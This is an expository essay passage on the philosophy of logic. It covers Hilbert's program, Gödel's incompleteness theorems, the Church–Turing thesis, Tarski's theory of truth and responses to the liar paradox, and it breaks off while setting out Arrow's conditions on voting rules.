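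These histories are better at explaining why an organized movement broke up than why people stopped believing its best-known doctrine. Hempel was an insider with no wish to rescue metaphysics, and he gave up on a sharp criterion because every version he examined had failed. In an interview with Bryan Magee in the 1970s, Ayer said that the main defect of logical positivism was that nearly all of it was false, though he still believed in the same general approach.

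Church's argument refutes the 1946 definition, and Berlin's refutes the 1936 definition. Nobody who understands these arguments defends those definitions. No single argument refuted the broader idea that an untestable claim is meaningless. Philosophers abandoned it because a series of definitions failed, and because the reply that saved it from contradiction also took away most of its force.

A more modest empiricism continues in the philosophy of science. Philosophers still study how evidence confirms theories, now often using probability theory, and still count it against a theory if no observation could bear on it. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen held that a theory about electrons means what it seems to mean and is true or false, but that scientists can accept it while believing only what it implies about things we can observe. This view is about what we have reason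 to believe, so it needs no criterion of meaning. However, it relies on a distinction between what we can and can't observe, and critics have asked why that distinction should matter so much if better instruments keep changing what we can observe.

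## Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Hilbert's program

In the 1920s David Hilbert thought mathematicians could go on reasoning about infinite collections as long as this never led them to a false conclusion about things they could check. His attitude to infinity resembles van Fraassen's attitude to electrons. Russell's paradox had cast doubt on reasoning about collections, and L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl wanted to give up much of ordinary mathematics because it treats infinite collections as finished wholes. Hilbert wanted to keep all of it and prove that it would never lead to such an error.

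Hilbert wanted mathematicians to put mathematics into a formal system, and then prove by elementary means, which he called *finitary*, that no derivation in the system ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Finitary reasoning is about objects that we can survey completely, such as rows of strokes. For example, we can see that 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 by joining 11 and 111 in either order. A finitary claim about all numbers is a rule for what to assert about any particular number we are given, not a description of an infinite collection. The claim that a system is consistent has this form, because it is about derivations, and a derivation is a finite row of symbols even if its subject is infinite sets.

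Logicians can prove that the logic of "not" and "if" is consistent. Its axioms are true whichever truth values we assign to the simplest sentences, and its rule of inference never leads from truths to a falsehood. A contradiction is always false, so the axioms and rule cannot produce one.

Hilbert also had a reason to think that consistency would be enough. Suppose a system uses infinite sets to prove that an equation holds for every number, but the equation fails for 17. A simple calculation in the same system then proves this failure, so the system is inconsistent. If we knew the system was consistent, we could trust every equation of this kind that it proves.

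The main strategy was to eliminate "every" and "some" from derivations, so that nothing in them referred to the infinite (Zach 2026, *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*). In 1928 Hilbert announced that his colleagues had proved the consistency of arithmetic and had nearly finished a proof for analysis, the theory behind calculus. The proof he relied on turned out to be flawed (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hilbert's Program*).

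### What Gödel proved

Gödel announced his first theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930. John von Neumann, who had worked on Hilbert's program, was in the audience, and soon wrote to Gödel that he had derived a second theorem from it. Gödel had already found it himself. In modern form, the two theorems are:

- *First incompleteness theorem.* If a formal system F is consistent and contains a small amount of arithmetic, then there is a sentence in its language that F neither proves nor refutes.
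- *Second incompleteness theorem.* If F is consistent and contains slightly more arithmetic, then F does not prove Con(F), the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's consistency in the standard way.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, seven axioms about zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication are enough for the first theorem, while the standard proofs of the second also need some induction. Peano arithmetic (PA) has an induction axiom for every formula in its language, so both theorems apply to it. They also apply to standard set theory.

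Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies only to formal systems that contain enough arithmetic. Alfred Tarski showed that a formal system for Euclidean geometry can prove or refute every sentence in its language, and the same is true of arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Taking every truth of arithmetic as an axiom would also leave nothing undecided, but no machine could then identify the axioms, so this would not be a formal system.

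Gödel did not find a truth that nobody could ever prove. If F leaves a sentence undecided, we can add that sentence to F as an axiom, but the new system, if consistent, will leave some other sentence undecided.

### The proof

Gödel began by coding formulas as numbers. Suppose we give the symbol "0" the number 1 and "=" the number 2. We can then code "0 = 0" as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and recover the formula by factoring 90. We can code whole proofs in a similar way. Because a machine can check proofs in F, there is an arithmetical formula Prf(*x*, *y*) that is true when *x* is the code of a proof of the formula with code *y*, and F can verify or refute it for any two particular numbers. If ⌜A⌝ is the code of A, we can express "F proves A" as ∃*x* Prf(*x*, ⌜A⌝), or Prov(⌜A⌝) for short.

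The next step is the *diagonal lemma*. For any formula A(*x*), there is a sentence D such that F proves:

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝)

To construct D, let *d*(*n*) be the code of the sentence we get by substituting the number *n* for the variable in the formula with code *n*. Let *b* be the code of the formula A(*d*(*x*)), and let D be A(*d*(*b*)). We got D by substituting *b* into the formula with code *b*, so the code of D is *d*(*b*). D is therefore equivalent to A(⌜D⌝).

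If we apply the lemma to "not provable", we get a sentence G such that F proves G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

1. Suppose that F proves G. Then some number is the code of the proof, and F can verify this, so F proves Prov(⌜G⌝). But F also proves ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), because this is equivalent to G. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G.
2. Suppose that F is consistent and proves ¬G. Then F proves that some number is the code of a proof of G. But there is no such proof, and F can verify of each particular number that it is not the code of one. So unless F proves false claims that a number with some checkable property exists, it does not prove ¬G.

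If F is consistent, G is also true, since G is equivalent to the claim that F does not prove G. The lemma shows that G and ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) have the same truth value, not that they mean the same thing, so the common description of G as a sentence that says of itself that it is unprovable is not strictly correct.

The second step assumes more than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by redefining proof so that a proof of a sentence counts only if no proof with a smaller code establishes the sentence's negation.

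The first step is an elementary argument that if F is consistent, F does not prove G. The second theorem comes from carrying out this argument inside F. If F contains enough arithmetic, it proves Con(F) → G, where Con(F) is ∀*x* ¬Prf(*x*, ⌜0 = 1⌝). So if F is consistent, it cannot prove Con(F), because it would then also prove G.

The proof of the second incompleteness theorem requires the formal system F to prove some general facts about Prov, the formula that expresses provability in F. For example, F must prove that if A and "if A, then B" are both provable, then B is too. Some formulas are true of exactly the provable sentences, but F can't prove these facts about them. Unlike the first theorem, the second therefore depends on how we express consistency.

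### Mechanical procedures and the Church–Turing thesis

In 1931 Gödel proved his results for a system based on *Principia Mathematica* and for certain extensions of it. To cover every formal system, he needed an exact account of what a machine can check. An example is enough to show that a task has a mechanical method, but showing that it has none requires a definition that covers every possible method.

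Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a definition of computability in the mid-1930s, and the three turned out to be equivalent. Turing's definition used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of rules. The *Church–Turing thesis* is that someone can compute a function by following a mechanical procedure if and only if a Turing machine can compute it.

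This definition allows another proof of incompleteness. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a formal system correctly proved or refuted every sentence of the form "this program will stop". We could then search through its proofs to find the answer for any given program, which would give us a method Turing proved cannot exist. So every formal system that never proves a false sentence of this form or refutes a true one must leave some of them undecided.

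Nearly everyone accepts the Church–Turing thesis, which is rare for a philosophical analysis. The agreement between independent definitions of computability is some evidence for it, though they could all have missed the same thing. Turing's own argument is better evidence. He considered a person calculating on paper, who can distinguish only finitely many symbols, see only a small part of the page at once, and be in only finitely many states of mind. A Turing machine can imitate each step such a person takes. In ninety years nobody has found a function that people can clearly compute by rule but a Turing machine cannot.

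The Church–Turing thesis has had a few doubters. László Kalmár suggested in the 1950s that people might be able to find each value of a function by some correct argument, even if no single procedure worked for all of them. Gödel, who had praised Turing's analysis, later objected that the mind keeps developing, so its possible states might have no finite limit. These doubts are more about whether human thought is mechanical than about what a mechanical procedure is, and they don't affect the incompleteness theorems, since a formal system has fixed rules by definition. Whether some physical device could compute more than a Turing machine is also a separate question. The thesis sets no limit on time or paper, so it counts as computable many functions that nobody could compute in practice.

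### The argument against Hilbert's program

Most philosophers think that the second theorem defeated Hilbert's program. Applied to PA, the argument is:

1. PA can reproduce any finitary proof.
2. If PA reproduced a finitary proof of its own consistency, the result would be a proof of Con(PA).
3. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA).
4. So if PA is consistent, there is no finitary proof that it is.

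The argument also rules out a finitary proof that set theory is consistent. Set theory includes arithmetic, so such a proof would show that PA is consistent too. The argument's third line is Gödel's theorem, and the first two are bridging premises.

In 1931 Gödel did not accept the first premise, and left open that there might be finitary methods that the systems he discussed could not reproduce. Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays wrote to him that January that he too regarded the matter as "in no way" settled. In 1934 Hilbert claimed that Gödel had shown only that later consistency proofs must use the finitary standpoint "in a sharper way". The logician Sergei Artemov quotes the passage in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024).

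Hilbert never defined "finitary", so nobody can prove the first premise. But the main attempts to define the term support that premise. William Tait argued that finitary reasoning is what all nontrivial reasoning about numbers presupposes, and identified it with a system much weaker than PA. Georg Kreisel's broader account makes it exactly as strong as PA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone since about 1934 has agreed that PA can reproduce all the methods that Hilbert's school accepted as finitary before Gödel.

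In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen published a proof that PA is consistent, using a principle that goes beyond PA, namely that every descending sequence of *ordinals* ends. The ordinals continue the whole numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and eventually ω × 2, ω² and ω^ω. A descent from ω, for example, must first step down to some finite number, perhaps a million, and after that at most a million steps remain. In outline, Gentzen gave each derivation an ordinal and showed how to turn any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. A single derivation of a contradiction would therefore produce an endless descent through the ordinals, which the principle rules out.

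Gentzen's proof needed the principle that every descent through the ordinals below ε₀ ends, where ε₀ is the ordinal that comes after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. PA can prove this for descents from any particular ordinal below ε₀, but it can't prove that it holds for all of them. Gentzen called the principle indisputable, and since finite expressions can stand for the ordinals, it is not obviously about infinite objects. Still, it takes some thought to see that the principle is true, and someone who doubted PA might well doubt it too. Gentzen gave mathematicians another reason to believe that PA is consistent, but not the kind Hilbert had promised.

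### Whether the formula expresses consistency

Michael Detlefsen attacked the second premise. He argued that even if PA doesn't prove Con(PA), it may prove another formula that expresses consistency just as well. One candidate is the claim that 0 = 1 has no proof in Rosser's sense, where a proof counts only if no proof of the sentence's negation has a smaller code. PA can prove this easily. It proves that 0 ≠ 1, and that no number smaller than the code of this proof is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 would therefore have a larger code and would not count.

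But someone worried that PA contains a contradiction wants to know whether there is any proof of 0 = 1, not whether there is an early one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Hilbert would probably not have accepted these notions of proof.

Detlefsen also answered Craig Smorynski's argument that the first theorem is enough to defeat the program. If finitary mathematics is a formal system, there is a sentence G that it can neither prove nor refute, and G is a general claim of the kind Hilbert thought finitary. Ordinary mathematics can prove G, so it proves a finitary claim that finitary reasoning can't. Detlefsen replied that Hilbert needed only that ordinary mathematics never conflict with finitary mathematics. That may be right, but a finitary proof that they never conflict would show that ordinary mathematics doesn't prove 0 = 1, so the second theorem would still be an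 obstacle.

Artemov has argued since 2019 that PA does prove its own consistency. In the latest version, *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he holds that for Hilbert the consistency of PA was an infinite series of claims C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, where C(*n*) means that *n* is not the code of a derivation of 0 = 1. Con(PA) is the single sentence ∀*x* C(*x*), which Artemov thinks is too strong. The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary numbers and also of structures with extra elements larger than every ordinary number. Con(PA) is false in some of these structures because an extra element satisfies the formula for being the code of a derivation of 0 = 1, even though no actual derivation has such a code.

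Artemov proves the series with a *selector*, a computable function that turns each *n* into a proof of C(*n*) in PA:

1. Take any derivation in PA and find how complex its formulas are.
2. PA can't define truth for its whole language, but it can define truth for sentences up to any given level of complexity. Choose a level that covers the derivation.
3. Prove in PA that every line of the derivation is true in this sense and that 0 = 1 is not. So the derivation does not contain 0 = 1.
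4. Prove in PA that this method works for every derivation.

This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem. Peano arithmetic proves that for every derivation there is a proof that the derivation doesn't end in a contradiction, but it doesn't prove that no derivation ends in one.

In a 2019 exchange on a mailing list, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Richard Heck objected that the formal claim is too easy to prove. For any *n*, we can check whether it is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. If it is not, the calculation proves C(*n*). If it is, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including C(*n*). So even a weak arithmetic can show that a system proves every C(*n*), whether or not the system is consistent. For example, it can show this of PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom.

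Artemov replied that this was not his proposal. In his later papers he agrees that the easy selector proves nothing about consistency, and requires a selector to come from a genuine argument that the derivation contains no contradiction. He adds that defenders of the usual view also rely on informal judgment when they reject Rosser's formula. They do, but they need it only to agree that Con(PA) expresses consistency. After that, a proof of Con(PA) in a system we trust shows that PA is consistent. A proof in such a system that a selector works does not show this, as Heck's example makes clear, so Artemov must rely on the informal argument to show that PA is consistent.

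Getting from a proof of each C(*n*) to the conclusion that they are all true also takes a further step. PA can prove this step for any particular *n*, but proving it for all *n* at once would amount to proving Con(PA). It is also unclear why consistency should be treated as a series. Artemov points out that mathematicians prove some general principles, such as a version of induction, one formula at a time. But they do so because no single sentence of PA expresses those principles. A single sentence can express consistency, just as one can express that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Any objection to the consistency sentence based on the extra elements in unusual structures would apply equally to the sentence about primes.

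Other logicians have worked with selectors without drawing Artemov's conclusion. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the method to set theory and thinks it matters because it distinguishes two kinds of uniform proof, not because it challenges Gödel. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) describes a limit on the method, which is that PA can't use it to prove that PA together with Con(PA) is consistent.

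This limit matters more for Hilbert's program than the dispute about what "consistency" means. Hilbert wanted to use a part of mathematics that nobody doubts to guarantee the rest. The proofs that Artemov's selector produces use PA's own axioms, so they offer little to anyone who doubts PA. Artemov also accepts that set theory still cannot be proved consistent in PA.

### What remains of the program

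Solomon Feferman and Stephen Simpson pursued more limited versions of Hilbert's aim. In 1988 Simpson drew attention to a system that reasons about infinite sets and proves, for example, that every continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum. For a wide class of statements about numbers, this system is *conservative* over the weak arithmetic that Tait identified with finitary reasoning, meaning that any statement in the class that the system proves can also be proved in the arithmetic. Hilbert was therefore right, for this part of mathematics, that we can use the infinite in proofs and then eliminate it.

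Simpson's system can't prove some standard results, such as the theorem that every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers has a limit. Feferman allowed stronger systems, and argued that one conservative over PA is enough for all the mathematics that science needs. Sieg's *Proof theory* (1998) calls it surprising that most of classical analysis fits into theories conservative over PA or parts of it. These results don't rescue the original program, because they leave out much of set theory and, in Feferman's case, assume PA.

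Nobody who understands the incompleteness theorems disputes them. Few dispute Zach's conclusion in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* (2005) that the program can't be carried out as Hilbert conceived it but had many partial successes. This conclusion is slightly less secure than the theorems because it also depends on what "finitary" means.

Gödel's theorems don't directly refute the formalist view that mathematics is symbol manipulation, since a formalist can accept that no one set of rules settles every question and that we have no finitary guarantee against contradiction. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 6.2% of those who answered the question about the foundations of mathematics favored formalism. Hilbert was not a simple formalist, since he thought finitary statements were meaningful and true. Many scholars read him as treating only the rest of mathematics as an instrument.

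## Tarski on truth

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to the claim that G is not provable. If we replace "provable" with "true", we get a version of the ancient *liar paradox*:

(L) Sentence L is not true.

L means that L is not true. So if L is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, then what it means is the case, so it is true. Calling L neither true nor false doesn't avoid the contradiction, because a sentence that is neither is not true, and it follows again that L is true.

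This reasoning relies on a principle that seems too obvious to doubt. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who published a long study of truth in 1933, illustrated it like this:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

On the left, the quotation marks produce a name for a sentence. On the right, we use the sentence itself to talk about snow. The general pattern is the *T-schema*:

X is true if and only if *p*

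In this schema, any sentence may replace *p*, as long as a name of that sentence replaces X. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, Tarski (1944) wrote that the schema was not a definition of truth, because each instance covers only one sentence. He proposed using it as a test, on which a definition of truth for a language is adequate if every instance of the schema for that language follows from it. Two definitions that pass this test must apply to the same sentences, since both count "Snow is white" as true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. Tarski also wanted a definition that did not rely on other unexplained words about language and the world, such as "refers".

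By the schema, "Sentence L is not true" is true if and only if sentence L is not true. But the quoted sentence is L, so L is true if and only if it is not true. Tarski traced the contradiction to two assumptions, that ordinary logic holds and that a language can contain names for its own sentences, the word "true", and every instance of the schema. He thought changing logic was hardly worth discussing, so he gave up languages of that kind.

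### The undefinability theorem

We can't ban sentences that refer to themselves without banning arithmetic, because the diagonal lemma shows that any language that can express enough arithmetic contains such sentences. Tarski used the lemma to prove that the language of arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences.

1. Suppose that some arithmetical formula True(*x*) applies to the codes of exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Then True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A holds for every sentence A.
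2. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L such that L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝).
3. If we take L as the sentence A in line 1, we get True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L.
4. So True(⌜L⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝), which is a contradiction. There is no such formula.

The theorem gives another way to prove incompleteness. Arithmetic has a formula for "provable" but none for "true", so the provable sentences can't be the same as the true ones. If everything provable is true, some truths are not provable.

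Tarski's remedy was to use two languages. The *object language* contains the sentences we want to call true or false, and the *metalanguage* is the language in which we do so. If German is the object language and English the metalanguage, an instance of the schema is "'Schnee ist weiss' is true in German if and only if snow is white." We must be able to name and translate every sentence of the object language in the metalanguage. The metalanguage must also have greater logical resources, since otherwise we could usually rebuild the liar paradox. To define truth for the metalanguage we need a further language above it, and so on up a hierarchy. Even set theory, in which mathematicians can formalize nearly all their proofs, can't define truth for its own sentences.

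Tarski's theorem rules out only a definition of truth that covers every sentence of a language at once, so it does not conflict with the partial definitions Artemov used in his argument about consistency.

### A definition for a small language

If a language has only finitely many sentences, we can define truth for it with a list: *x* is true if and only if *x* is "Snow is white" and snow is white, or *x* is "Grass is green" and grass is green, and so on to the end. Most languages have infinitely many sentences, so we need rules that use the parts of a long sentence to determine when it is true. But the parts of a sentence may be neither true nor false. "Everything is even" is false of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, but its part "*x* is even" has no truth value until we decide what *x* stands for.

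Tarski therefore began with *satisfaction*, a relation between formulas and *assignments*, which give each variable an object to stand for. Consider a language with variables, the symbols ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and ∀ ("every"), and a single predicate E, which means "is even". Its variables range over the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The definition has four clauses:

- An assignment satisfies E*x* if and only if the number it gives to *x* is even. (The same goes for the other variables.)
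- An assignment satisfies ¬F if and only if it does not satisfy F.
- An assignment satisfies F ∧ G if and only if it satisfies F and it satisfies G.
- An assignment satisfies ∀*x*F if and only if F is satisfied whatever number we give to *x*, with the other variables left alone.

A sentence, which is a formula with no variable left free, is true if and only if every assignment satisfies it. As an example, take the sentence:

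¬∀*x* E*x* ∧ ¬∀*x* ¬E*x*

The sentence ¬∀*x* E*x* ∧ ¬∀*x* ¬E*x* means that not everything is even and not everything fails to be even. We can start with any assignment. If we change it to give *x* the number 1, the changed assignment does not satisfy E*x*. The original assignment therefore does not satisfy ∀*x* E*x*, so it satisfies ¬∀*x* E*x*. If we give *x* the number 2 instead, the changed assignment satisfies E*x* and so does not satisfy ¬E*x*. The original assignment therefore does not satisfy ∀*x* ¬E*x*, so it satisfies ¬∀*x* ¬E*x*. Since the original assignment satisfies both halves, it satisfies the whole sentence. The same reasoning applies to every assignment, so the sentence is true. If the variables ranged only over 2 and 4, the same calculation would show that the sentence is false.

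The clauses explain satisfaction for long formulas in terms of satisfaction for shorter ones, so they don't yet let us eliminate the word "satisfies". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* describes how to eliminate it, by saying that an assignment satisfies a formula if and only if some relation that obeys all the clauses holds between them. For arithmetic, such a relation is an infinite collection, but the quantifiers of arithmetic range only over numbers. The metalanguage therefore needs greater resources to quantify over these relations, which is why the definition does not conflict with the theorem.

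In 1956 Tarski and Robert Vaught published a version of Tarski's definition of truth for languages whose symbols can have different meanings in different structures. Logicians now routinely use versions of it. We use this notion of truth when we say that one formula is true and another false in the world of Ann and Bob, who each love only themselves. The theorem and the method are as settled as anything in logic.

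### Whether Tarski explained what truth is

Many scientifically minded philosophers of the early 1930s avoided the word "truth" because they could not see how to fit it into a scientific account of the world. Some philosophers thought that Tarski had also removed this worry. Karl Popper wrote that after Tarski's teaching, "I no longer hesitate to speak of 'truth' and 'falsity'." Hilary Putnam, however, wrote that, judged as philosophy, the theory "fails as badly as it is possible for an account to fail". Raatikainen quotes this verdict in *Truth, Meaning, and Translation* and contrasts it with the enthusiasm of Popper and Carnap.

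The most influential criticism came from Hartry Field, who admired Tarski's results. In *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, Field (1972) argued that Tarski had reduced truth to reference without explaining reference. If we add names to our small language, we need a clause for what each name refers to. Tarski's method gives us a list on which a name refers to an object if and only if the name is "Frankreich" and the object is France, or the name is "Deutschland" and the object is Germany, and so on. The word "refers" does not appear after "if and only if", but the list does not explain how "Deutschland" came to refer to Germany.

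Field compared this with valence, a number that chemists use to predict how an element combines with others. A nineteenth-century chemist could have defined valence with a list that gave +1 for potassium, −2 for sulphur, and so on. The list would have been correct, but it would not have shown that valence was a physical matter. Chemists wanted to know what about the atoms gave them these valences, and they eventually found out. If such a list were enough, Field joked, witchcraft would be compatible with physics as long as witches cast only finitely many spells, because we could define "cast a spell on" by listing the witches and their victims.

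Field thought we should keep Tarski's account of how the truth of a sentence depends on what its parts refer to, and look for a separate theory of reference. He hoped it would draw on causal connections between people's use of a name and the thing it names, as Kripke had suggested. Some later writers doubt that Tarski shared Field's aim of reducing truth to physical facts. Whether or not he did, Field is right that Tarski's list of what each term refers to does not accomplish that reduction.

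A related objection is that a definition for one language doesn't explain what truth in German has in common with truth in English. Someone who knew only the German list could not use it to work out what truth in Japanese is, or even extend the list to a new German name. Putnam raised a similar problem about possibility. If English speakers had used "white" to mean what "green" means now, "Snow is white" would have been false even though snow was white. Yet if we replace "true" with Tarski's definition, it follows from little more than logic that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

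A defender can reply that Tarski was defining truth for a language whose words already have fixed meanings, and that English with different meanings would be a different language. This answers Putnam's example, but only by taking meaning for granted. Tarski needed to know which sentences of the metalanguage translate those of the object language before he could test a definition. Donald Davidson accepted this and reversed the method, assuming that we already understand truth and using definitions like Tarski's to describe what the sentences of a natural language mean.

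Tarski's own claims were modest. He said he had made precise Aristotle's idea that it is true to say of what is that it is. But he did not think there was one right conception of truth, and he joked that he would not mind if a world congress voted to call his notion "frue" instead. He said people could accept his conception and remain realists, idealists, or whatever they were before.

Supporters of two opposed views of truth have since claimed Tarski. *Correspondence theorists* hold that a sentence is true because it corresponds to how things are. They can point to satisfaction, which connects words with objects, and add a theory of reference like the one Field wanted. *Deflationists* hold that there is little more to truth than the T-schema, and that we need the word "true" mainly to generalize. If a friend says that snow is white, we can agree by repeating the sentence. But to agree with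 everything that follows from a theory, we have to say something like "Everything that follows from it is true." Tarski had made a similar point with "The first sentence written by Plato is true." We can't replace this with Plato's sentence because nobody knows what it was.

The disagreement is largely over whether truth explains anything. Field, who later became a deflationist, argued in 1972 that we need a substantial notion of truth to learn from other people. When a friend returns from Alabama and reports a foot of snow, we judge that the report is probably true and infer that there was snow. A deflationist can reply that we need only believe that this friend would not report snow unless there was some. On this view, the word "true" just lets us say the same about many reports at once.

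*Epistemic* theories, which define truth as roughly what we would be justified in believing under ideal conditions, fit Tarski's schema less easily. Suppose no evidence could ever show whether the number of dinosaurs alive on a certain day was even. An epistemic theorist who accepts the schema seems forced to say either that the number was neither even nor not even, or that ideal conditions would somehow reveal the answer. Neither reply contradicts the schema, but both are hard to believe.

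In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 51.4% of those who answered favored a correspondence theory, 24.5% a deflationary theory and 10.2% an epistemic one. Support for correspondence had fallen somewhat in comparable departments since 2009. So philosophers who agree on Tarski's theorem and definition disagree widely about what truth is. Ordinary speakers may find the schema easier to accept than any theory of truth. Tarski mentioned a group in which only 15% agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality", while 90% agreed that "It is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing.

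### Kripke's fixed points

Tarski's hierarchy keeps formal languages consistent, but it describes English poorly, because English has one word "true" and not a series of them. *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (Kripke 1975) uses an example from the Watergate scandal to object to the idea that speakers silently attach a level to the word each time they use it. Suppose John Dean, Richard Nixon's former White House counsel, says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. In the hierarchy, a statement can be about the truth of another only if it is on a higher level, so at least one of these statements can't be about the other. Yet we can often tell which is true. If Dean has said one true thing about Watergate, Nixon's statement is false. If everything else Nixon has said about it is also false, Dean's statement is true.

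Kripke also saw that we can't identify paradoxical sentences by their form. "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false" is an ordinary remark. But it becomes paradoxical if it is the only thing Jones says about Watergate, and Nixon's own assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false except for one: "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true."

Kripke's solution allows some sentences to have no truth value. We start with a language in which "true" is undefined for every sentence, and then fill in its meaning in stages. Suppose there was a cover-up, Dean's only other statement was "There was a cover-up", and Nixon's only other statement was "There was no cover-up".

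1. The facts make "There was a cover-up" true and "There was no cover-up" false, so we record these values.
2. Nixon's statement that everything Dean says is false now comes out false, because we have recorded a true statement by Dean. We don't need to know anything about Dean's other statement.
3. Both of Nixon's statements are now false, so Dean's statement that everything Nixon says is false comes out true.

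Later stages can add values but never change those already recorded. Since a language has only so many sentences, the additions must eventually stop, though perhaps only after infinitely many stages. Kripke called the result a *fixed point*. At a fixed point, any sentence A has the same status as "A is true", so the language contains its own word for truth. L never gets a value, because we would need to know its value before we could work it out. Neither does "This sentence is true", which gives us nothing to check, although it is not paradoxical.

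This doesn't refute Tarski's theorem, which assumes that every predicate either applies or fails to apply to each thing. But we can't say in Kripke's language that L is not true, because "L is not true" is just L, which has no value. We can describe L's status only in a metalanguage. Some familiar logical principles also fail. "L or not L" has no value, and neither does "L is true if and only if L" on the usual definition of "if".

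According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011), Field made a major advance in 2008 by adding a better "if" and a series of operators that mean "determinately". He can then say that the liar sentence L is not determinately true. But we can also form the sentence "This sentence is not determinately true". He needs a stronger operator to describe its status, and so on without end. Philosophers use the term *revenge* for this pattern, in which the words introduced to solve the paradox make it possible to state a new one.

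### Revision and true contradictions

Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap developed a different approach, the *revision theory*, which treats truth as a concept with a circular definition. We begin with a guess about which sentences are true, use the T-schema to calculate a better guess, and repeat. Suppose we first guess that no sentence is true. Then the sentence L, "L is not true", comes out true at the first revision, not true at the second, and alternates forever. "Snow is white" comes out true at the first revision and stays true, and "'Snow is white' is true" does the same one revision later.

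The revision theory keeps ordinary logic at every step and explains why we go back and forth when we think about L. But *Liar Paradox, The* notes that the theory no longer lets us read the T-schema in the naive way. "L is true if and only if L" can't hold within a single step, so it becomes a rule for getting from one guess to the next. The theory also faces a revenge problem. It classifies L as unstable, but if the language can express "stably true", we can ask about "This sentence is not stably true."

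Graham Priest accepts the contradiction and holds that L is both true and false, a view he and Richard Routley named *dialetheism*. In ordinary logic, every sentence would then be true, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose A and not-A are both true, and let B be any sentence. Since A is true, "A or B" is true. But not-A is also true, which seems to rule out A and leave B. Priest rejects the last step because, if A is both true and false, "A or B" and not-A can both be true even though B is false.

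But we use this step constantly. If we know that the keys are in the drawer or the coat, and they are not in the drawer, we look in the coat. A dialetheist can say that the inference is safe when no contradiction is involved, but that condition is hard to express, because if some contradictions are true, a sentence that is "not false" may also be false. Dialetheists also need to deal with Curry's paradox, which concerns the sentence "If this sentence is true, then 1 = 0". If we assume that the sentence is true, it follows by the T-schema that 1 = 0. So if it is true, then 1 = 0. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and 1 = 0. Nobody wants to accept that conclusion, and the argument does not use "not", so dialetheists have to restrict the rules for "if".

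Of the respondents to the 2020 survey question, 12.4% thought that some contradictions are actually true, 4.8% thought them possible but not actual, and 71.4% thought them impossible. The question was not specifically about the liar, so the figures don't show how many of the majority prefer Tarski's hierarchy to truth-value gaps or revision. No solution to the liar has won general acceptance, and each gives up something that most people would like to keep. But supporters of all these approaches accept Tarski's proof, and disagree only about which of its assumptions fails for the languages we speak.

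## Arrow's impossibility theorem

Kenneth Arrow took a course in logic from Tarski as a college student in New York, and about ten years later applied logical methods to voting. He started from a puzzle that Condorcet published in 1785, in the same book as the theorem about juries. Suppose that three voters rank three alternatives from best to worst:

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

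Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever alternative the group chooses, two of the three voters would prefer the same other alternative.

Condorcet and his successors studied particular voting methods. Arrow instead listed properties that a good method should have and proved that no method has them all.

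### The five conditions

Suppose there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of people, numbered from 1 to *n*. Let *x* Rᵢ *y* mean that person *i* ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, and *x* Pᵢ *y* that *i* ranks *x* strictly higher. A person's ranking may contain ties but no cycles. A *profile* ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ lists everyone's rankings, and we want a rule that turns each profile into a social ranking R, with P for strict social preference. In their modern form, Arrow's conditions are:

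- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule gives a result for every possible profile ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩.
- *Social ordering.* The result is always a ranking without cycles. For all *x*, *y* and *z*, either *x* R *y* or *y* R *x*, and if *x* R *y* and *y* R *z*, then *x* R *z*.
- *Weak Pareto.* If everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, so does society. If *x* Pᵢ *y* for every *i*, then *x* P *y*.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The social ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how people rank *x* against *y*. If Rᵢ and R′ᵢ agree about *x* and *y* for every *i*, then R and R′ agree about *x* and *y*.
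- *No dictator.* Nobody always gets their way. There is no person *i* such that, in every profile and for all *x* and *y*, if *x* Pᵢ *y* then *x* P *y*.

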